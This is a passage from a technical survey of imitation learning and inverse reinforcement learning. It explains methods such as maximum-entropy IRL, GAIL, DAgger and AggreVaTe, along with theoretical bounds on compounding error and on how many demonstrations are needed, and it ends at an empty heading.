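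Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to 12 weeks of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a map of more than 300,000 road segments. They described routes with 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They then used the model to predict the most likely route for 7,403 held-out trips, given each trip's start and end. The predicted route overlapped with the real one for 79% of the distance, compared with 78% for the best competing method and 72% for the fastest route. The model was a useful improvement over predicting the fastest route, but the choice among inverse reinforcement learning methods made little difference.

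This model gets rid of the all-zero reward, since a demonstrator with nothing to gain would act at random. It does not get rid of the ambiguity. In its step-by-step form, the probability of an action is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q and V are the long-run values of the action and the state, including a bonus for randomness. Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. Any function can take the place of V, and the resulting reward explains the behaviour perfectly. Setting V to zero everywhere gives a reward of log π(a | s), which just pays the agent for doing what the demonstrator usually does.

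The last two terms are the potential-based shaping that DeepMind described. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) therefore concludes that behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to such a term. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward can take any value in situations the demonstrator never reaches. Because these results are proven, better algorithms cannot remove the ambiguity, but different data can. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that demonstrations of the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determine that reward up to a constant.

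Recent work has reduced the computation needed to pick one reward from the set consistent with the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) first estimates the demonstrator's policy π(a | s) by ordinary classification. It then imposes a rule that singles out one value function V and solves the resulting equation by regression. This avoids running reinforcement learning again after each change to the reward.

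### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Classic apprenticeship learning depends on hand-picked features and must solve a new reinforcement learning problem in each round. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) removed both requirements. The method is based on the *occupancy measure* ρ_π(s, a), the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. A policy's value under any reward is the sum of ρ_π(s, a)·r(s, a) over all state-action pairs. An imitator with the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator therefore has the same value under every reward, including rewards that no list of features would capture.

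Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning on the inferred reward, produces a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Inferring the reward is therefore unnecessary if the aim is only to imitate. But exact matching is impractical because a few recordings contain only a tiny fraction of the possible state-action pairs, and the imitator would have to avoid all the others. Ho and Ermon instead used a distance measure derived from a classifier.

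The classifier D(s, a) estimates the probability that a pair came from the imitator rather than the demonstrator. The full objective is

min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where H(π) measures how random the policy is and λ sets how much that counts. For a fixed policy, the best classifier is

D(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / (ρ_π(s, a) + ρ_E(s, a))

With this classifier, the first two terms equal the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, apart from constants. This divergence is zero only when the measures are identical. Training alternates between the two networks:

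1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the classifier to raise D on the imitator's pairs and lower it on the demonstrator's.
3. Use −log D(s, a) as the reward, estimate the total that follows each action, and make actions with high totals more likely. A limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies keeps the change small.
4. Repeat with the new policy.

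If the demonstrator visits a pair three times as often as the imitator, D is 0.25 and the reward is about 1.39. If the imitator visits it three times as often, D is 0.75 and the reward is about 0.29. The reward is therefore low at the edge of the kart's track, where the demonstrator seldom went. Steering back leads to states with higher reward, so the imitator can learn to recover without anyone labelling the correct action, but it has to discover the recovery by exploring, which uses environment steps.

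The demonstrators in the experiments were policies trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true reward. Each recorded trajectory supplied about 50 state-action pairs. The table shows scores for six simulated robots, with the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 100.

| Robot | Recorded decisions | Cloning | Adversarial imitation | Environment steps for adversarial imitation |
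| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 200 / 1,250 | 1 / 95 | 101 / 100 | 25 million |
| HalfCheetah | 200 / 1,250 | −4 / 84 | 101 / 108 | 25 million |
| Walker | 200 / 1,250 | 0 / 24 | 73 / 102 | 25 million |
| Ant | 200 / 1,250 | 39 / 77 | 76 / 98 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 4,000 / 12,000 | 13 / 59 | 107 / 108 | 75 million |
| Reacher | 200 / 900 | 82 / 98 | −61 / 89 | 10 million |

Adversarial imitation did far better than cloning on the five walking and running robots when demonstrations were scarce. Cloning did better on Reacher, an arm that moves its tip to a target. The exact figures for the first five robots are somewhat uncertain because they seem to come from one trained policy per entry. For example, cloning's raw score on Walker fell from 5,947 with 11 trajectories to 1,264 with 18. But the gaps for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid are too large and consistent to be explained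 by variation between training runs.

Ho and Ermon report that their method needed about as many environment steps as it took to train the demonstrators with reinforcement learning on the true reward. In these tests, demonstrations replaced the reward function but saved little or no trial and error.

### Reducing the environment steps

The original method wastes experience. For most of the robots, it collected 50,000 steps, updated the policy once, and discarded them. Off-policy methods store old steps and learn from them repeatedly. In 2018, Kostrikov and colleagues reported that their off-policy version, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, reduced the number of environment steps by a factor of ten on average. They also corrected a flaw in the reward. Because −log D is always positive, an agent can earn more by prolonging a run past the point where the demonstrator would have finished.

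Better exploration has further reduced the number of episodes imitators need. Many off-policy imitators use one network, called a critic, to estimate the long-run cost of each action, and explore only through the randomness of the policy. *IL-SOAR* (Viel, Viano and Cevher, 2025) trains several critics on different parts of the data and assumes a low cost where their estimates differ, so the imitator tries actions whose results are uncertain. With 16 demonstrations on each of four simulated robots, this change improved three existing methods, and reached the best performance of the originals in about half as many episodes.

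Another approach is to learn a model of the environment and plan with it. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) use demonstrations to help estimate the reward and interaction to learn how the environment works. In their analysis, the imitator needs less of both kinds of data when the total reward varies less from run to run. Their practical version matched or beat the efficiency of existing methods.

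Adversarial methods adapt easily to demonstrations without actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) gives the classifier a state and its successor instead of a state and an action. Viel and colleagues prove a guarantee for environments with a finite number of states that also covers this case, with the same formula for the number of demonstrations. The guarantee assumes that the true cost depends only on the state, so video alone would not be enough if, for example, the amount of force mattered and the camera could not show it.

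### Exceeding the demonstrator

Ranked demonstrations can let an imitator surpass its demonstrator, because they show which direction is better. In 2019, Brown and colleagues trained a reward network on demonstrations that were all imperfect but came in order from worst to best. The network gives each trajectory τ a total reward R(τ), and the modelled probability that trajectory j is better than trajectory i is

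P(j better than i) = exp(R(τ_j)) / (exp(R(τ_i)) + exp(R(τ_j)))

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities agree with the ranking. Suppose three drivers fall off the track five, three and one times a lap, and the driver with the fewest falls is ranked first. A reward of −1 per fall then gives the correct order of each adjacent pair a probability of 88%. Reinforcement learning on that reward trains a policy to avoid falling at all, which none of the drivers achieved. On several Atari games and simulated robots, the resulting policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

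The improvement depends on the learned reward capturing why some demonstrations rank above others. If the driver who fell least was also the slowest, a reward for going slowly fits the ranking as well as a reward for not falling, but the policy that maximizes it is to stay parked. More varied demonstrations make such coincidences less likely.

Even a very coarse ranking can help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) finds the set of rewards compatible with several imperfect demonstrators. That set includes a constant reward, which does not distinguish good behaviour from bad, so the method chooses the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrators' average behaviour from that of a policy known, or assumed, to be much worse.

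### Acting when the reward is uncertain

When neither rankings nor a second environment is available, the designer has to choose a policy while several rewards remain possible. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, choose the policy with the best worst-case result across all rewards consistent with the demonstrations. A reward is consistent if the demonstrator's total under it is within ε of the highest possible.

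Their example has two routes and two candidate rewards. The top route earns 100 under reward A and 70 under reward B, while the bottom route earns 90 under both. The demonstrator takes the top route. With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent with this choice, because the demonstrator falls only 20 short under B. The maxmin policy takes the bottom route, because the top route could earn as little as 70.

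This caution is most useful in a new environment. If the demonstrations contain no ice, the weight on ice could be anything from −1 to 1, and the maxmin policy plans for −1. Huang and colleagues report that their agents avoided potentially harmful states and imitated the demonstrator elsewhere. But the policy will also avoid a new bridge that is safe. The choice of ε also matters, because if every reward is tiny, no policy can fall 25 short and the demonstrations rule nothing out.

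Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, gives each reward a probability instead. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, and the demonstrator picks a route with probability proportional to exp(0.1 × its total reward). The demonstrator would take the top route 73% of the time under A and 12% of the time under B. After one demonstration of the top route, the probability of A rises to 86%. The top route has the higher expected reward, about 96 against 90, but there is still a 14% chance that B is correct and the top route earns 20 less than the better route.

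The same calculation gives a 95% confidence bound on the loss, which is 20 for the top route and 10 for the bottom, so a cautious designer would still choose the bottom. A second demonstration of the top route raises the probability of A to 97%, and the top route's bound drops to zero. The maxmin choice does not change, since B is still consistent. In larger problems, a program draws many rewards from the updated distribution, calculates the policy's loss under each, and takes the 95th percentile as the bound.

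These bounds depend heavily on the assumed model of the demonstrator. If the driver takes the top route out of habit, the second trip adds no evidence about the reward, yet the calculation counts it as strong confirmation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out more generally that when the model of behaviour is wrong, the inferred reward may not be the demonstrator's. The percentage attached to a bound therefore gives no assurance unless someone has checked the model.

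Often the designer knows most of the reward, such as finishing the lap quickly, but not the rules about what to avoid. Constraint learning infers these rules from actions or places that the demonstrator avoided even though they would have increased the known reward. Scobee and Sastry showed in 2020 how to do this with the maximum-entropy model. Suppose the model predicts that 60% of fast laps would cut across the grass, but none of ten recorded laps does. If crossing were allowed, the chance of all ten laps avoiding the grass would be about one in 10,000. Forbidding the grass makes the recordings about 10,000 times as likely under the model, so the program adds that constraint.

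A constraint can carry over to a new task with a different goal, and an agent that respects it will not violate it for a larger reward. This strictness is a disadvantage if the demonstrator merely disliked the grass and would have crossed it in an emergency. The method is also weak at detecting constraints on places the demonstrator had little reason to go. If only 1% of fast laps would pass near a cliff, forbidding the cliff makes the ten recordings just 1.1 times as likely, so the demonstrations contain almost no evidence of the danger, however serious it is.

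## What proofs say about how many demonstrations are needed

For both the kart and the simulated humanoid, corrections on the imitator's own path worked where extra demonstrations did little or nothing. Theorists have tried to establish when this must happen. The answer depends on how often the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator after training on N recorded runs, and on how much harm a disagreement can do by the end of a run.

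### The quadratic bound

Suppose each decision costs between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. Let e be the imitator's error rate, which is the probability that it would choose a different action, averaged over the H steps of a demonstrator's run. Until its first mistake, the imitator follows the path that the demonstrator would have taken, so the chance of at least one mistake in a run is at most H·e. After a mistake, the imitator may be in a state that no recording covers. In the worst case it then pays 1 at every remaining step, or at most H in total. The imitation gap is therefore at most

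J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ He · H = H²e

With an error rate of e = 0.001 and runs of H = 100 steps, the imitator makes a mistake in at most 10% of runs and loses at most 100 when it does, so the bound is 10. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a tighter version that applies when the error rate is the same at every step. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), and the imitator then loses H − t + 1. Adding this up over all 100 steps gives 4.9.

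The expected loss can reach the full 10 when all the mistakes fall on the first decision. Suppose the imitator takes a wrong turn at the start in 10% of runs and otherwise never errs. Its average error rate is still 0.001. If the wrong turn leads into a pit with no way out, the imitator loses 100 in those runs, so the expected loss is 10. Ross and colleagues cite an example of this kind from Ross and Bagnell (2010).

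They also cite a more natural case, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The previous item is always correct in training, but in use it is the program's own last output, so one error can spoil the outputs that follow. By their formula, an error rate of 0.001 in training leads to about 4.7 mistakes per 100 items in use, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent.

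### Recoverability and the linear bound

The quadratic bound assumes that one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, but often a competent driver could take over and recover. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator makes every later decision. A task is *recoverable* if u is small and does not grow with H.

To derive a bound from u, imagine a series of runs in which the imitator makes the first t decisions and the demonstrator makes the rest. At t = 0 the demonstrator makes every decision, and at t = H the imitator does. Raising t by one changes a single decision, which matters only if the two would act differently there, and then adds at most u. If e is now the imitator's error rate *on the states it reaches itself*, the H changes add up to at most

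J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ uHe

With e = 0.001, H = 100 and u = 1, the bound is 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. In the kart game, u is about 1 because a fallen kart goes back to the middle of the track. On a cliff road, u can be close to H, which makes the bound about H²e.

The comparison between 10 and 0.1 makes interactive methods look somewhat better than they are, because the 0.1 assumes an error rate of 0.001 on the imitator's own states, where distribution shift makes that rate harder to reach. DAgger's labels make it achievable, but only if a single policy can fit all the states collected. Ross and colleagues prove that one of DAgger's policies then has a gap of at most uHe plus a constant, which doesn't grow with H but could easily exceed 0.1 in these examples.

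With a fixed number of runs per round, the proof also requires a number of rounds proportional to u²H². That is on the order of a million for a 1,000-step lap, although the kart needed only fifteen.

### Limits for small state spaces

Neither bound gives the number of demonstrations needed, because neither specifies how e falls as N grows. In the example with the pit, a single recorded run shows the correct first turn, and as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, a cloned policy that copies it loses nothing. The example proves that a given error rate can cause a large loss, but not that cloning needs many demonstrations.

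Rajaraman and colleagues studied how well any method can do with N demonstrated runs of H steps each. They considered tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, where the right action in one state reveals nothing about any other state or time step. If the demonstrator is deterministic, cloning falls short of its expected total reward by at most about |S|H²/N. In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it performs the N runs itself and asks the demonstrator what to do at every step.

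Any N demonstrations will miss some states. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, explain that at each step the imitator has a chance of about |S|/N of meeting such a state and having to guess, where |S| is the number of states. By step t, the chance that it has guessed wrongly is about |S|t/N. If a wrong guess is irreversible, the lost reward over all H steps adds up to a gap between expert and imitator proportional to |S|H²/N. With 10 states and 100 steps, and ignoring constants, a gap of 1 takes 100,000 demonstrations.

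Knowing the dynamics reduces this number, because the imitator can plan a way back to familiar states. The 2020 paper's method copies the demonstrator wherever the recordings show what it did. Elsewhere, it plans to visit states about as often as the demonstrator did. Its gap is at most about |S|H^(3/2)/N, so the same example takes about 10,000 demonstrations. The 2021 paper proves that the exponent of 3/2 is the best possible with three or more states. It also shows that knowing the demonstrator is optimal can reduce the gap further, but only if the dynamics are known too. In the hardest example, which has four states, the gap then grows only in proportion to H. In practice, knowing the dynamics means having an accurate simulator, or enough interaction to learn one, as in adversarial imitation.

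### Log loss and whole trajectories

These limits apply to an imitator that learns every state and time step separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that sharing weights in this way removes much of behavior cloning's apparent disadvantage.

Their argument counts the runs that contain a mistake, while the classical argument counts individual mistakes. An average error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps could mean that 10% of runs contain one mistake each, which could reduce the average total reward by as much as 10. It could also mean that 0.1% of runs are wrong at every step, which reduces it by at most 0.1. The classical bound has to allow for the larger loss.

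Log loss, the negative log-likelihood that cloning normally minimises, limits the share of faulty runs directly. The log-likelihood of a run is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its decisions, plus terms for the environment that the policy can't affect. Minimising the loss therefore amounts to finding the policy under which the recorded runs, taken whole, are most probable. Suppose there are |Π| candidate policies and the demonstrator's is one of them. Standard results on maximum likelihood then show that the distance between the imitator's distribution of runs and the demonstrator's falls in proportion to log|Π|/N. (The measure is the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions.)

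For a deterministic demonstrator, this distance limits the chance of a disagreement anywhere in the imitator's run. That chance is the same in the demonstrator's runs, because the two paths coincide until the first disagreement. The proof can therefore move from the demonstrator's states to the imitator's without picking up the extra factor of H. A faulty run costs at most R, the largest possible total reward, so with probability 1 − δ

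J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / N

With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 140·R/N. If a run either succeeds or fails, R is 1, and 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within ten percentage points of the demonstrator's for any horizon. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals H, and the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed gap grows in proportion to H.

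The table gives the bounds of Foster and colleagues for deterministic demonstrators, without constants. |Π_h| is the number of candidates for step h alone.

| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total of at most R | R·log\|Π\| / N | H·R·log(max \|Π_h\|) / N |
| Up to 1 per step | H·log\|Π\| / N | H²·log(max \|Π_h\|) / N |

The bottom right entry is the quadratic case that Rajaraman and colleagues studied, so the two analyses agree. DAgger keeps its advantage in that column, where queries replace R with u. With shared parameters, queries give no general advantage. Foster and colleagues prove that some tasks with only two candidate policies have a gap of at least a constant times H/N for every method, even when u is 1 and the imitator knows the dynamics.

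For example, suppose one run in N starts on a track where the two candidates steer differently at every step. N recorded runs have about a 37% chance of all missing that track. The imitator's own runs start there just as rarely, so querying the expert during them seldom yields useful information.

Foster and colleagues also describe tasks in which queries help a great deal. In one, the demonstrator never visits a particular state, but its answer there would reveal which candidate it is. An imitator that goes there on purpose can identify the demonstrator almost at once. DAgger would not, because it doesn't explore deliberately. In another task, the demonstrator's first move follows a very complicated random pattern, but any first move is easy to correct on the next one. DAgger only has to learn the correction, not the pattern that cloning must learn. The researchers call both examples somewhat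 contrived.

Counting mistakes gives the same improved bound as log loss if the trained policy fits the recordings perfectly. But if training leaves an average error of ε per decision, the gap can again reach R·H·ε. With log loss, a remaining error of ε adds only about R·ε, but here ε is the total for the whole run, so keeping it constant over longer runs requires greater accuracy at each decision.

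More demonstrations are needed when the demonstrator chooses at random among actions, because the imitator has to estimate probabilities and the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. When every step can earn up to 1, the gap is about H·√(log|Π|/N). For H = 100, reducing the gap to 1 takes about 10,000·log|Π| demonstrations, compared with 100·log|Π| for a deterministic demonstrator. Queries can't improve this in general either. The number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with H if no single action changes the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount, and it doesn't depend on H if the total reward has a fixed limit.

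To test the theory, Foster and colleagues cloned trained networks into new networks of the same design, so that the imitator could represent the demonstrator exactly. They rescaled rewards so that the total stayed the same as runs grew longer. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the gap hardly changed as H rose from 50 to 500. On the Atari game BeamRider, it shrank slightly, perhaps because longer runs contain more decisions to learn from. Both tasks are repetitive, so a longer run does not require a more complicated policy.

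In the text task, a small language model had to close all the open brackets in a string in the right order. The gap did grow with H, even though the model used the same parameters at every step. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex policy. The size of the trained weights, a rough measure of complexity, also increased with H. Their bound therefore removes only the direct effect of the horizon, and an engineer still has to check whether longer tasks also need more complex policies.

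The assumption that the imitator can represent the demonstrator is just as important. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested imitators that lacked some of the demonstrator's information and so could not copy it exactly. Cloning's error grew strongly with the horizon, while DAgger's grew less. The paper suggests that this mismatch, rather than a shortage of demonstrations, may be the main reason cloning gets worse on long tasks. That would fit the kart example, where a linear policy was unlikely to match a person's steering everywhere.

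### Continuous actions

An imitator can match a discrete choice such as "left" exactly, but it will almost never do so for a steering value of 0.3. By the strict standard of the log-loss proof, an output of 0.301 is a mistake, so every run contains a mistake and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied how much such small errors can grow.

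They considered *stable* systems, in which the effect of a small disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody controls the system and when the demonstrator does. They constructed tasks of this kind in which a "simple" imitator's error in use is at least about 1.05^H times its error on the demonstrations, up to a fixed ceiling, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200, although stability would seem to make small errors harmless. A simple policy depends only on the current state, changes smoothly with it, and adds the same kind of randomness, if any, in every state. Ordinary regression usually produces such a policy.

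The construction uses two systems, A and B, that look identical in the demonstrations. A small early error makes the imitator drift in a direction that the demonstrator never goes, so the imitator has no example of how to respond. Let a be the strength of its response to the drift. In one version, each step multiplies the drift by 1.5 + a in system A and by a − 0.875 in system B. To make the drift shrink, a has to be below −0.5 in A but above −0.125 in B. With the best compromise, about −0.31, the drift grows by 19% per step in both systems, or 31-fold in 20 steps.

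Doing nothing would be safe, since both systems settle by themselves. But the demonstrations also show a correction in another direction, and copying it removes what keeps system A stable.

More complicated policies can avoid this problem. A policy that alternates between a = −1.5 and a = 0.875 cancels the drift completely within two steps in either system, though the drift may first grow to as much as 2.4 times its original size. A policy with memory can identify the system from the effect of its last action. A policy that picks between the two responses at random will soon pick the right one, although rare runs go badly wrong first. Diffusion policies can represent such a random choice, so Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that they may help even when the demonstrator has only one way of doing the task. This fits the earlier finding that standard benchmarks contain few conflicting demonstrations.

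In simulations of the hard system, policies trained by regression performed worse when run, even as their error on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies did better, and producing actions in blocks of four or eight improved them further. Random actions beat every trained policy, which shows how artificial the system is. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but the gap between the expert and the learned policy did not grow with the horizon there, so the exponential bound describes a worst case rather than the usual result.

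The exponential result depends on the imitator not knowing the dynamics and on the demonstrations being narrow. An imitator that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the real system stable. If the demonstrator's states are spread widely and smoothly enough, for instance by added noise, plain cloning avoids the exponential growth. This supports the old practice of disturbing the demonstrator during recording.

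If the system is unstable without control, however, no choice of policy is enough to keep errors from compounding. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed high-dimensional unstable systems in which the error doubles at every step for any method that learns only from demonstrations. An error of 0.001 then reaches its maximum in about ten steps.

Rounding actions into bins returns the problem to the discrete case, but the rounding errors can compound. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the effect of these errors grows only polynomially with H if the system is stable and the policy's action probabilities satisfy a smoothness condition.

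Two other papers from 2026 question the usual explanations of why blocks of actions help. One explanation is that blocks leave fewer decisions in which to make a mistake. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tested policies that decide at every step but base each decision on an earlier state. They performed about as well as policies that use blocks, so having fewer decisions can't be the whole reason. The paper proves that predicting actions from past states reduces compounding error by itself.

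Another explanation is that a stable system absorbs errors while a block runs. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tracked action errors in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. The errors clearly shrank in few states, and they often grew where the measurement was conclusive. Stability is therefore a doubtful assumption for robot manipulation, though much of the theory relies on it.

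### Noisy demonstrators, small networks and changed environments

Cloning's guarantee compares the imitator with the demonstrator's recorded behavior, including its mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard, requiring the imitator to match what the demonstrator would achieve without those mistakes. If 5% of the demonstrator's actions are random noise, only 0.6% of 100-step recordings are free of noise. The paper proves that once the noise rate exceeds roughly 1/H, where H is the number of steps in a run, learning from recordings alone takes a number of demonstrations exponential in H. If the imitator can query the demonstrator, the number of runs needed grows at most with the square of H. The imitator chooses the path, so noise in the answers affects the labels but doesn't push the run off course.

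Queries can also help when the imitator's network is too small to copy the demonstrator. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which the demonstrator's choices are complicated but the long-run value of each action is simple, for example because many choices are equally good. Its method uses queries to learn a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator without reproducing those choices. The paper proves that no method using only recordings can do this in general. In simulated control tasks, the method scored higher than cloning and DAgger, and its lead was largest when the imitator's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's. However, the number of queries that the proof requires is very large, growing with at least the fifth power of H.

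All of these guarantees assume that the imitator will act in the environment where the demonstrations took place. If the dynamics change, even unlimited demonstrations may contain none of the states the imitator will encounter. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) restores a guarantee by letting the policy stop. The method needs recordings of the states the demonstrator visits in the new environment, but not its actions. It selects a small set of policies that all fit the original demonstrations, puts one in control, and stops as soon as any of the others would act differently.

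When policies are deterministic and the total cost is bounded, the number of recordings needed does not depend on the horizon. It is proportional to log|Π|/ε², where ε bounds both how often the policy stops in the original environment and how much extra cost it incurs in the new one. The guarantee covers only the cost before the policy stops, so it is useful for a car that can pull over but not for a helicopter in the middle of a roll.

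## What proofs say about imitation against reinforcement learning from scratch

The bounds on demonstrations compare an imitator with its demonstrator. To measure how much the demonstrator helps, theorists also have to work out how long an agent would take to learn from the reward alone.

### Why trial and error can be exponentially slow

Suppose an agent must open a lock with a six-digit code, and its reward is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. A random attempt succeeds one time in a million, and a failure rules out only one code. With A choices at each of H steps, there are A^H possible codes. Here A is 10, so each extra digit makes the search ten times as long. If someone who knows the code demonstrates it once, the agent can copy it.

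The search is much easier if the learner can see its progress. Suppose a light stays on as long as every digit so far is correct. A systematic learner can then find the digits one at a time. It makes at most nine mistakes per digit, so it needs at most 55 attempts. A learner that keeps pressing digits at random until it earns a reward still needs about a million.

*Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses a lock with 100 steps and ten actions, and hides the signs of progress in complicated observations. Random exploration opens the lock with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but BRIEE, an algorithm designed for problems with this structure, solves it without any demonstrations. The failure of random exploration is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning in general would fail. A proof that demonstrations beat *every* reinforcement learner needs a problem that gives no clues along the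 way.

### Learning from the demonstrator's long-run costs

The best-known proof of this kind concerns the remedy that Ross and Bagnell proposed for the car at the cliff. They call it AggreVaTe, short for "Aggregate Values to Imitate". Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the demonstrator finish the run. Over all the states s₁, …, s_m collected so far, AggreVaTe trains the policy to minimise

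Q\*(s₁, π(s₁)) + … + Q\*(s_m, π(s_m))

Suppose the cost is 1 if the lock stays shut and 0 if it opens. If the earlier digits are right, the correct next digit has a long-run cost of 0 and the other nine have a long-run cost of 1. The demonstrator's costs therefore give immediate feedback on each digit, even when the lock has no light.

*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to neural networks. Its algorithm, AggreVaTeD, adjusts the network's weights to make actions with low long-run costs more likely, and doesn't need to store data from earlier rounds. Many reinforcement learning algorithms make a similar update, but they must estimate the costs from the learner's own runs, which are poor at first.

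### The binary-tree theorem

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches on a binary tree. Each run starts at the root, and the learner goes left or right at every state until it reaches a leaf. Only the leaves have costs, which are random, and the learner wants the leaf with the lowest average. The measure is *regret*, the total extra cost over N runs compared with always taking the best path. For a tree with S states, Sun and colleagues proved that

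- every reinforcement learner has an expected regret of at least order √(SN) on some choice of leaf costs;
- AggreVaTe, with access to Q\*, has a regret of at most order ln S.

The proof for reinforcement learning treats each leaf as a slot machine with an unknown average payout. Trying one machine reveals nothing about the others, so the learner has to try them all. A known lower bound for slot machines then gives √(SN).

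AggreVaTe can find the correct path without trying every leaf. Its first run takes an arbitrary path and receives the long-run costs of both actions at every state along it, including the root. The costs at the root identify the correct first turn, which rules out half the tree. The second run follows that turn and reveals the next one, and so on.

A tree with 20 levels has about a million states, half of them leaves. AggreVaTe finds the best path after at most 19 runs. The theorem's ln S is about 14, which differs from 19 because such bounds drop constants. A reinforcement learner's average regret per run after N runs is at least of order √(S/N), so, again ignoring constants, it needs about 100 million runs to bring this down to 0.1.

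The gap narrows when the long-run costs are noisy, as they are if the demonstrator finishes each run only once. AggreVaTeD's regret is then at most of order

ln S · (√(N·ln S) + √(N·ln(2/δ)))

with probability 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this is about 13 times smaller than √(SN) for 20 levels and about 5,000 times smaller for 40. The advantage still grows exponentially with depth, but for a tree of moderate size it is much less dramatic than 19 runs against 100 million.

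### The gap in general problems

For any problem with S states, A actions and H steps, Sun and colleagues prove that regret is at most on the order of H·Q_max·√(S·N·ln A), where Q_max is the demonstrator's largest long-run cost. They compare this with the regret bound of a 2010 reinforcement learning algorithm, HS·√(HAN), and conclude that imitation is better by a factor of about √(HAS).

The factor of √(HAS) probably overstates imitation's advantage, because it compares two upper bounds, and the one for reinforcement learning may be loose. It is clearly loose when each run has just one decision. With S equally likely starting states, the reward learner must then find the best of A actions separately for each state, and standard bandit methods achieve a regret of order √(SAN). Sun and colleagues prove that no imitator can do better than order √(S·N·ln A) here if its long-run costs are noisy.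 The real gap is therefore about √(A/ln A). With 1,000 states and ten actions, that is a factor of 2, while √(HAS) gives 100. The imitator keeps this smaller advantage because it learns the costs of all ten actions at once, while the reward learner learns only the cost of the action it takes.

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) proves that reinforcement learning can need exponentially more samples than imitation learning, even when the learner has a good representation of the problem.

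### What the theorem assumes

The tree theorem assumes an optimal demonstrator. This matters because Q\* measures what the demonstrator would achieve after each action, not the best possible result. If the best leaf is on the left but the demonstrator would take a wrong turn on the way, the long-run cost of going left may look high. AggreVaTe would then discard the half of the tree that contains the best leaf.

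The theorem also assumes access to Q\*, which is far more than a recording contains. A recorded run shows the cost of what the demonstrator did, but not what would have happened after other actions. Estimating the costs of those other actions requires the demonstrator to take over repeatedly or a program to calculate them. Viano and colleagues need just action queries, provided their model can represent Q\*. Knowing the reward function is not enough, because it shows which states are good but not which actions lead to them. Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems in which an imitator that knows the reward exactly still needs a number of runs proportional to the number of states.

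In the tree, however, an imitator doesn't need the demonstrator's long-run costs. The start is fixed and each action always has the same result, so the imitator can repeat one recorded optimal run. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* proves that, in a similar family of problems, one sequence of the demonstrator's observations, without its actions, lets an imitator find the optimal policy in a number of runs proportional to H, while any reinforcement learner starting from scratch needs on the order of 2^H. At each step, the imitator can try both actions and see which one leads to the demonstrator's next state.

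These proofs show that demonstrations can save an exponential amount of trial and error, but not that savings this large are typical, because the researchers designed the problems to make searching as hard as possible and following a demonstrator easy.

### Experiments with long-run costs

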